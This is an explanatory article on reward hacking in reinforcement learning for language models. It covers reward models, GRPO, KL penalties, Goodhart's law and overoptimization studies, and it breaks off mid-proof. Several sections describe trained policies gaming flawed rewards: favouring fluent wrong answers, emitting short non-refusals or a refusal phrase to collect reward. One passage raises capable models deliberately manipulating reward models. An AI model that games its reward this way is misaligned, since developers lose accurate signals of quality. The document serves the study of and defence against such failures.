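# Reward hacking from imperfect reward models trained on little data, and corrections that check scores against reference answers

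## Reward models, reference answers and how training uses them

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number (the reward) and shifts towards outputs that earn more reward. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, to make its replies more helpful or its reasoning more often right. The reward is hard to produce because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply, and paying people to grade every output costs too much. So developers often train a second model, the reward model, on a limited number of graded examples and use it to grade the outputs that training generates. The reward model makes mistakes, and training can reinforce them. When a question has a known answer, as a sum does, developers can check for these mistakes by comparing the output with that answer.

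### The policy and its responses

The language model under training goes by the name *policy*. A policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and a response is one complete output. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write as

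$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where x is the prompt, y the response and y<sub>j</sub> its j-th token. Training changes these probabilities. It makes some responses likelier and, because the total always comes to one, makes others rarer.

In reasoning tasks, a response usually consists of a rationale (the written steps) and a final answer. A computer can easily check the final answer, but the rationale is much harder to check. This difference causes most of the difficulties with answer-based rewards.

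### The reward model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the standard method into three steps. People give feedback on sample outputs, a reward model is trained to imitate that feedback, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is normally a language model itself, with one change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this change as a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token into a single number, the score r(x, y).

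The training data are mostly comparisons, each with a better response y<sub>w</sub> and a worse one y<sub>l</sub> to the same prompt. To learn from them, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model from the study of human choice. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the first response is the better one:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

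The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is low when the better response scores well above the worse one. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the better response leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two. Training therefore adjusts the model most for pairs in the wrong order and very little for pairs that the model already separates widely.

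The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged, and a score of 2.0 is neither high nor low in itself. Where to put zero is therefore a convention. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI's InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Combining a reward-model score with a fixed number, such as a bonus for a right answer, requires some choice of this kind.

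A reward model is also limited by the quality of the comparisons it learns from. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the labellers' choices predicted the others' choices with 69.6% accuracy. That is respectable given how often the labellers themselves disagreed, but it still puts about three pairs in ten in the wrong order. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a reward model with a finite training set also has to score responses unlike any it was trained on, increasingly so as training moves the policy away from where it began.

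### The reference answer

Many datasets, especially in mathematics, store a correct answer with each question. This reference answer is also called the "ground truth" or "gold-standard answer". An answer check, often called a verifier in the literature, is any procedure that compares a response's answer with the reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes the simplest kind, in which a program extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. Other answer checks use a language model as the judge. Both kinds usually output 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Some developers use that output as the entire reward, without a reward model, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

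Reference answers can also supply the comparisons that train a reward model, without a human judge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Language Model Reasoning with Self-motivated Learning*, assume that a rationale leading to the right answer should rank above one leading to a wrong answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, applied the same idea to about 618,000 problems in English and Chinese. They sampled six responses to each problem and checked the final answers. They discarded problems where all six responses were right or all six were wrong, because these gave no right-wrong pairs to compare. If k of the six are right, the problem yields k × (6 − k) pairs, which is nine when half are right and five when only one is. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss above, averaged over those pairs.

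The labels are easy to produce, but every pair contains one correct response and one incorrect one, so the reward model is never directly taught which of two correct rationales is better. It will still give them different scores, and those may well track quality, but only as a by-product of learning to tell correct responses from incorrect ones. A rationale that reaches the correct number through faulty reasoning also counts as a good example.

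### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm for the reinforcement-learning stage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. A step begins with one prompt, to which the policy writes a whole group of responses: 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, 32 in those of Yang and colleagues. A reward model, an answer check or some mixture of the two then gives each response i a reward r<sub>i</sub>. Next the algorithm converts rewards into advantages:

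$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where μ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage measures how much better than its group a response scored, in units of the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses earn 3, 1, 1 and −1. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Had all four rewards been ten points higher, the advantages would have come out the same. That suits a reward model, whose scores mean something only relative to one another. If every response earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group teaches nothing, which happens often when the reward can only be 0 or 1. Gupta and Joshi list several variants of the formula, among them one that leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

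The update then raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in responses with a negative one. In the basic version, every token in a response has the same advantage, so a sound step in a low-scoring response also becomes less likely. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can usefully move any token's probability.

Before training starts, developers also freeze a copy of the policy, called the reference policy, and during training they penalize the policy for moving away from it. The reference policy is a model that may well get the question wrong, and it is unrelated to the reference answer, which is a piece of data that states what is correct. Yang and colleagues use both in the same training run, with the reference answer to check answers and the reference policy to limit drift.

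The charge is a coefficient β times the KL divergence between the two policies:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero while the policies are identical. A policy that always gives one particular response, to which the reference policy assigned a probability of 1 in 100, stands at about 4.6 nats. How much β matters is easiest to see in the policy that would be optimal if training maximized the raw score minus the penalty. Zeng and colleagues give it in closed form:

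$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So a one-point lead in score multiplies the odds of one response against another by e<sup>1/β</sup>. At β = 0.5 that is a factor of about 7; at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. (GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so these figures do not carry over to it directly.)

The InstructGPT paper uses the KL penalty to limit overoptimization of the reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Recent work on reasoning often drops it. *AgentMath* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it and takes its rewards from a rule-based answer check, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes training with little or no KL term as common practice. The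 case for dropping the penalty is stronger when the reward comes from a rule, because unfamiliar text does not by itself make a rule less accurate, but it is weaker if the policy can exploit flaws in the rule.

Feng and colleagues used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It makes the same kind of clipped update, but its baseline is an additional model's prediction of future reward instead of a group average.

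### Names for what goes wrong

Reward hacking is when the policy gains reward through errors in the reward instead of by doing the task better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it similarly and applies the term to both learned rewards and programmed tests. Skalse and colleagues (2022) gave a stricter definition, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) adapts to answer checks. Under the adapted definition, reward hacking occurs when the reward rises between two points in training while true correctness falls.

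The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a policy answers correctly 50% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the check accepts another 5% of the time, for an average reward of 0.55. If training changes those rates to 45% and 25%, the reward rises to 0.70 while correctness falls, which is reward hacking under both definitions. If training changes them to 55% and 25%, the policy has improved at the task, but most of the extra reward comes from wrong answers, which is reward hacking only under the looser definition. In both cases, the average reward alone isn't enough to tell how much comes from wrong answers, because it is the sum of the two rates.

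Experiments on reward hacking need a stand-in for true quality, which researchers call the gold reward. They call the score that training optimizes the proxy reward, and they measure it against the gold reward. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

Reward models and answer checks err in different ways. A *false high score* is a reward-model score well above what the response deserves, and it can be more or less severe. An answer check either accepts or rejects a response, so it can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the check accepts. For example, a program that looks for the characters "16" anywhere in a response would accept "161". A *false negative* is a right answer that the check rejects, as when the same program rejects "sixteen". Gupta and Joshi note that what counts as a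 false positive depends on the goal. If the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive. Answer checks can test only for the narrower sense, which considers just the final answer.

### Four responses to one question

A question from Feng and colleagues can illustrate these terms: Sam had 9 dimes in the bank, and his father gave him 7 more, so how many does he have now? The reference answer is 16. The four responses and their scores are invented.

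| Response | Text | Answer check | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right and clear | Sam starts with 9 dimes and receives 7 more. 9 + 7 = 16, so he now has 16 dimes. | accept | 1.2 |
| B: right and terse | 16 | accept | −0.4 |
| C: wrong but fluent | To find how many dimes Sam has now, we compare what was in the bank with what his father gave him. 9 − 7 = 2, so Sam now has 2 dimes. | reject | 2.0 |
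| D: wrong and garbled | dimes 9 the 7 bank so is 97 | reject | −1.5 |

The reward model correctly ranks the clear solution (A) above the bare number (B) and puts the garbled text (D) last. But it gives C, which is wrong, the highest score of the four, a false high score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, C's lead of 0.8 over A gives a 69% probability that C is the better response, and its lead of 2.4 over B gives 92%. Of the four pairs that contain one right and one wrong response, the reward model orders only the two involving D correctly. The answer check judges all four responses correctly, but it gives no basis for ranking A above B.

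## How a wrongly high score turns into learned behaviour

The four responses about Sam's dimes show how a scoring error affects the policy. Their scores average 0.325, with a standard deviation of about 1.36, and GRPO converts the scores into the advantages below. The last column gives the advantages that an answer check alone would have produced.

| Response | Score | Advantage from the reward model | Advantage from the answer check |
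|---|---|---|---|
| A: right and clear | 1.2 | +0.64 | +1 |
| B: right and terse | −0.4 | −0.53 | +1 |
| C: wrong but fluent | 2.0 | +1.23 | −1 |
| D: wrong and garbled | −1.5 | −1.34 | −1 |

Training with the reward model reinforces the wrong answer C about twice as strongly as the right answer A and makes the right answer B less likely. It even makes C's mistaken subtraction more likely.

### From one update to many

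One bad update matters little. What matters is whether later updates correct it or add to it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this for a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest version, where responses have nothing in common, each response has a logit (its log-probability before the probabilities are scaled to add up to one), and training changes it at the rate

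$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is the policy's current average score. A response therefore gains ground quickly only if it scores above average and the policy already produces it fairly often.

Suppose the policy starts out giving A 30% of the time, B 20%, C 2% and D 48%. The average score is −0.40. A's logit grows at 0.30 × 1.6 = 0.48 and C's at 0.02 × 2.4 = 0.048, a tenth of the speed. The policy therefore improves at first, because the most common response with an above-average score happens to be right. But when the average reaches 1.2, A's advantage is zero, while C still scores 0.8 above average. Once the average passes 1.2, A scores below average and training starts to remove it.

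The closed-form optimum from the previous section gives the endpoints. Each row in this table weakens the KL penalty β and so allows more optimization:

| β | Average score | Correct responses | Share of C | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | −0.40 | 50% | 2% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 82% | 11% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 75% | 24% | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.70 | 38% | 62% | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 3.9 |

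Accuracy peaks early and then collapses, but the average score rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

How soon this happens depends on how often the policy produces the overrated response. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable responses barely affect training over a given period. Improbable responses are also sampled less often. In a group of 64, a response with a probability of 2% appears about 73% of the time, and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears less than 1% of the time. But GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so when all the other responses score the same, a small false lead produces the same advantage as a large one. If 63 responses score 1.2 and one scores 2.0, the higher-scoring response gets an advantage of √63, or about 7.9, and it would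 get the same advantage if it led by only 0.01.

Some scoring errors are harmless or even helpful. In Shang and colleagues' analysis, a wrong score below the policy's average usually has little effect, because the response becomes less likely anyway. A middling score for a bad but common response can slow training, since the policy may get stuck on that response for a long time before finding a better one. An unfairly low score for a mediocre response can help by keeping the policy from getting stuck on it.

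This makes a reward model's test-set accuracy a poor guide to how it will behave in training. The team trained each of four language models against 13 reward models and compared the reward models' ranking accuracy with the improvement they produced. An accuracy measure that ignored the probably harmless errors usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

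### Why the highest scores contain the most error

The same problem arises without training, whenever someone picks the best of many noisy measurements. A response can score high because it is good, because its score contains a positive error, or both, so choosing the top scorer selects for positive errors as well as quality.

In the simplest model, the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise with an average of zero. If both follow normal distributions, the expected true quality of a response with proxy score p is

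$$\mathbb{E}[\text{truth} \mid \text{proxy} = p] = \mu + (p - \mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{truth})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{truth}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

where μ is the average quality. The fraction says how much of an impressive score to believe. Let true quality have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With a noise variance of 1 the fraction is 1/2, so a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. With a noise variance of 4 it is 1/5, and the same score of 4 corresponds to a quality of 0.8.

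Now let each scorer pick the best of n responses:

| Noise variance | n | Expected top score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 |

The noisier scorer gives a higher top score, but the response it ranks first is worse. A high reward at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of a good policy and can even be a sign of a bad reward model.

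Even so, true quality rises with n for both scorers. The fraction in the formula is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected quality, though the gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) conclude in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that noise of this kind can reduce the benefit of optimization but cannot make true quality fall. They did see quality fall, so this noise could not be the full explanation.

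The effect of scoring errors on learned behaviour depends on how they relate to the behaviour that optimization favours, not on their size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every response's score, which makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking perfect.

### What can make true quality fall

People often discuss this under the name of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which it can happen:

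- **Regressional:** selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, as in the formula above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches regions where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the measure and the goal go together for some other reason, so raising the measure directly does nothing for the goal.
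- **Adversarial:** another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the measure.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiments mainly to extremal effects, which arise when training moves the policy away from the responses that the reward model learned from. If the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length well past the point where extra words help. Manheim and Garrabrant note that too few observations can produce the same failure, because a simple rule that fits familiar cases may be badly wrong elsewhere.

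Answer length can also illustrate the causal kind. If informative answers tend to be long, length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports something similar in a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. On 320 held-out examples, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, as 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The responses also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

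Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial effects, because they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

The noise may also be independent of quality but occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score most likely comes from a huge error on an ordinary response. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, compare several error distributions. With normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers fades extremely slowly. With exponential errors and a bounded goal, true quality plateaus. With power-law errors, which have even heavier tails, the correlation can turn negative,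 so that further selection does harm. By their rule of thumb, if a measure correlates with the goal at 0.99, selection with such errors is safe only down to about the top 14%.

A KL penalty doesn't solve this. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and performing no better. For example, suppose one in a million of the reference policy's responses wrongly gets a score of 1,000. A policy that produces such responses once in 200 tries raises its average score by about 5 points, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only about 0.04 nats.

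The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined don't seem to have heavy-tailed scores. On random text and on text from a chat model, most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with exceptionally high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by about 0.02. A better search might find a sequence that is easier to exploit, but on this evidence heavy tails are not the main reason quality falls.

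Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that error and quality depend on each other, and they give a small example in which this dependence is enough to make quality fall as scores rise. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. Responses within one point of the average get scores with an error of standard deviation 2, and all others get a score equal to their true quality. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has no heavy tail. Yet average quality is 0.74 among responses that score above 1, 0.57 among those above 2 and 0.34 among those above 3, because very good responses are rare and overrated mediocre ones increasingly outnumber them at higher scores. A reward model that is unbiased on average can therefore still make quality fall if it is least reliable about the kind of response that fills the top scores.

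### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and its score served as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. The team held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

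They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy as it is, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial gold score set to zero, the gold scores followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

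The two coefficients differ between the methods, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gains. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak.

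Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas to data rather than deriving them from a theory. However, they chose the best-of-n curve using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so quality held up for longer, and more training data helped. A larger policy made surprisingly little difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so KL isn't a suitable measure for comparing the two methods.

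Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the KL penalty, the standard protection against overoptimization. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, at a point that an unpenalized run would have passed through anyway, so in effect it worked like stopping early. It also allowed a higher proxy score at a given distance, but with no gain in the gold score. The team cautioned that this result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

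Later evidence is more favourable to the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares methods on Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In most cases, training without regularization improved only modestly on the starting model, and a KL penalty did decently well. A penalty on steep gradients consistently did best. These comparisons already used early stopping, so the KL penalty seems to have added some benefit beyond it. But a small KL does not guarantee safety. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01.

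Another defence is to pause optimization now and then, collect fresh feedback and train a new reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds adds β d log k to the final gold score, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that retraining slows overoptimization with diminishing returns. In Gao and colleagues' formula, retraining leaves α unchanged, so it does not address ordinary noise.

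More recent work supports the early part of these curves. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer proxies. In a simplified model, they derive that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the KL until the information in the training comparisons runs out. They tested best-of-n and a mathematical idealization of reinforcement learning, but did not train policies.

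Quality does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points to theoretical work in which it can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. In all the gold-reward experiments, the gold standard is itself a reward model, so the experiments measure how far a proxy departs from that model but not the model's own errors in predicting human preferences.

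### Wrong sums with high scores

Arithmetic avoids that last difficulty because a program can check whether an answer is correct. In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model of 124 million parameters to combine N numbers to reach a target K. For 2, 3, 4 and 6 with a target of 24, one solution is 4 + 6 = 10, 10 − 2 = 8, 8 × 3 = 24. The exact reward is 1 for a correct solution, 0.1 for valid steps that miss the target, and 0 for anything else. The team also trained a reward model on responses labelled with this exact reward.

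On familiar kinds of puzzle, the reward model nearly matched the exact reward. When each picked the best of five responses, 60% of the reward model's picks were correct, compared with 61.9% for the exact reward. On combinations of N and K that were missing from the training data, the reward model scored 10.5% and the exact reward 14.4%. Choosing from 20 responses instead of five on these combinations raised the exact reward's score to 26.9%, but the reward model's to only 12.7%.

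Reinforcement learning made the problem worse. Accuracy kept improving with the exact reward, but with the reward model it improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below where it had started. Zhang and colleagues found that the KL penalty was either so strong that the policy stopped learning or too weak to prevent the drop in accuracy. They replaced it with a rule that gave a reward of −40 to any response containing a token that was implausible under the starting model.

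Without either safeguard, accuracy soon dropped to zero. The team published six samples from that run. Four wrong solutions, with an exact reward of 0, scored 1.4, 3.3, 3.5 and 4.2. The solution that scored 4.2 was meant to reach 24 but ended with 21 + 2 = 23. The other two, which counted as correct under the exact reward, scored 6.0 and 8.9.

In these samples the right solutions outscored all the wrong ones, yet the policy still ended up producing wrong ones. The samples come from different puzzles, so the comparison is rough. Zhang and colleagues observe that late in training the policy tended to stick to certain incorrect responses with moderate to high scores. This looks like the trap Shang and colleagues describe, in which a bad response that is common and scores above average takes up the probability before the policy finds anything better. If so, a wrongly high score can lead the policy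 to learn a wrong response even when right responses score higher.

### Does training create failures or keep old ones?

A policy that fails after training may have failed before it too. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate failures caused by training from those already present. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images and text, with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The rewards were fixed rules with deliberate flaws, so the study shows how training on a flawed reward affects a model, but not how often learned reward models have such flaws. A model with 235 billion parameters judged the results.

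The crudest reward was based only on whether the model refused. Refusing scored +3 on a risky question and −1.5 on a harmless one, while answering scored −3 and +1.5 respectively. About 36% of the training questions were risky, so a policy that ignored the images would average +0.12 by always refusing and −0.12 by always answering. A penalty of 0.01 per word further discouraged long answers. A policy that could tell risky questions from harmless ones would do much better than either, but the rule still didn't check what an answer contained, so any six words that weren't a refusal got the full reward for answering a harmless question.

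The judge classed 42.6% of the smallest model's responses as reward hacking after the model was trained with this reward. The rate fell with model size, to 33.2%, 19.1% and 18.3%. But even for the largest model, the judge scored 54.9% of responses lower than the same model's responses from before reinforcement learning. Many of these were apparently worse but not bad enough to count as hacking.

To find out whether training had caused the hacking, Yao and colleagues defined a *newly rewarded failure rate*, which is the share of hacks among responses that earn a higher reward than the earlier model's response to the same question. Suppose 40 of 100 responses are hacks, and 50 of the 100 earn a higher reward than before. If 25 of those 50 are hacks, the overall hacking rate is 40% and the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%. The newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall rate in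 several of their settings, and they conclude that training actively creates failures.

The measure doesn't check whether the earlier response was also a hack, so it counts an old failure that now earns slightly more reward as a new one. It does show that the gains in reward were concentrated on bad responses, but the direct comparison of old and new responses is better evidence that training did damage.

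The choice of algorithm also mattered. In a stress test, one exact refusal phrase earned +5 and most other responses −1. GRPO ended with hacking rates of 48–53%, and RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, with 67–68%. Yao and colleagues think that GRPO's normalization dilutes extreme rewards, and the arithmetic is consistent with this. The division that magnifies a small false lead also limits a large one. If one response in a group of eight uses the phrase and the other seven score −1, its advantage is 6 under plain RLOO but only √7, or about 2.6, under GRPO.

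Yao and colleagues also tried a reward that gave credit for words shared with a reference answer. Hacking fell to 25.5% in the smallest model and 11.9% in the largest, and average response quality rose at every size instead of falling, but 26.4% of the largest model's responses were still worse than before training. When the reward also gave credit for naming things visible in the image, which a program checked by matching keywords, hacking rose by 2 to 3 percentage points at every size, since a response can list objects without using them. On questions about charts, where a large model checked whether responses drew on the image, a similar addition reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute this reduction to the more reliable check, though the task was also different.

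## Why small reward-model training sets make the errors worse

The flaws in Yao and colleagues' rewards were deliberate, but a learned reward model acquires its flaws in training. A shortage of training examples is an obvious possible cause. Feng and colleagues attribute false high scores in their own experiment to such a shortage but did not test this explanation. Other teams have varied the amount of data directly and found that more data helps, though each further gain takes much more data than the last.

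### What a few comparisons leave open

Suppose a reward model is trained on a single comparison of two answers about Sam's dimes, with A (right and clear) marked better than D (wrong and garbled). A rule that rewards right answers fits this comparison, but so does one that rewards fluency or length. Answer C is long, fluent and wrong, so the first rule would give it a low score and the other two would give it a high one. A second comparison, with A marked better than C, would count against the fluency and length rules, because C is as fluent as A and longer.

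Real reward models can represent far more rules. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal state, so each comparison sets one condition on the weights. With d weights and no more than d comparisons, some set of weights will generally satisfy every condition, even if the labels are random. Internal states often contain thousands of numbers, so a perfect fit to a few thousand comparisons is little evidence that the model has learned the right rule.

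Several rules can fit the same training data, and the one a reward model learns depends partly on its earlier training on general text and partly on chance, such as the order of the examples. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. Their scores for one answer about who created Superman varied widely. Some of that spread may be harmless, since the zero point of each model's scores is arbitrary.

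A small training set also misses most of what the policy will later write. Suppose the starting policy produces a certain kind of response once in 10,000 tries. A training set of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 responses, so it has an 18% chance of including at least one of that kind. A set of 100,000 comparisons would include about 20. If the reward model overrates the missing kind, training can make it common. A policy that always produced it would have a KL divergence from the starting policy of log(10,000), or about 9.2 nats. In general, M comparisons can be expected to cover the kinds of response that the starting policy produces at least once in 2M tries, and a policy that always produces one of these kinds can be within about log(2M) nats of the starting policy.

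Features unrelated to quality can also look predictive by luck. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant features each favour one response or the other at random in every pair. With 10 comparisons, about one of the features will match all ten labels. With 100 comparisons, a perfect match is practically impossible, but about 28 features will still agree with the labels at least 60% of the time, as often as many useful features do. With 1,000 comparisons, almost certainly none will reach 60%.

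Developers often get more comparisons by sampling several rationales for each question, but these are not independent examples. Yang and colleagues' six responses per problem yield up to nine pairs, but six scores have only five independent gaps between them, and the other gaps follow from those five. The six responses also deal with the same numbers, come from the same model and may share the same mistake. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss:

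$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of responses to one question, ρ is the correlation between them, and n<sub>eff</sub> is the equivalent number of independent responses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the same formula for panels of AI judges. If ρ is 0.5, six responses are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more responses to that question can't raise the total above 2. The formula strictly applies to averages, not to reward-model training, but it suggests that 1,000 new questions usually help more than 1,000 new rationales for old ones.

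### The data sweep of 2022

Gao and colleagues varied the number of training comparisons in the same gold-and-proxy design that produced their overoptimization curves. For the main results, they held the reward model at 12 million parameters. More data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the coefficients α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with reward-model size.

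Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not pass the threshold much earlier than small ones, though the team warned that this result contradicted some of its other internal findings and might be an artifact of the setup.

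A smaller dataset also means fewer training steps, which could have explained the poor results. To check, the team compared more passes over the same data with more data:

| Training | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| guessing | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

Training the reward models for four passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold score, but training them on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The improvement therefore came from the new examples rather than the extra training.

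The figure of 2,000 is unlikely to carry over to current systems. A reward model with 12 million parameters is tiny. Given the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one model of this size scored the correct answer, "A sponge", at 0.23 and a description of a tornado at 0.90. A reward model built from a stronger language model starts with better information about which features matter, and may need fewer comparisons to pick them out.

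### A law for data and optimization together

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula for what Gao and colleagues had left without one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from the reference policy, the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

so whichever of the two is smaller, the information in the data or the freedom to optimize, sets the limit.

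This result follows from a simplified model with a large pool of possible responses, where the true quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response in the pool is a candidate answer with probability p. Someone has compared M pairs from the pool without knowing in advance which prompt would come up or which responses were good. The reference policy picks a candidate independently of quality, so its average quality is μ. The trained policy may use the comparisons, and its gain Δ is how far its average quality rises above μ.

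The proof that Δ cannot exceed a certain size has two halves. The first limits the gain through K:

1. Under the reference policy, the quality R of the chosen response is a normal draw. For any positive number t, the average of e<sup>t(R−μ)</sup> is therefore at most e<sup>t²σ²/2</sup>.
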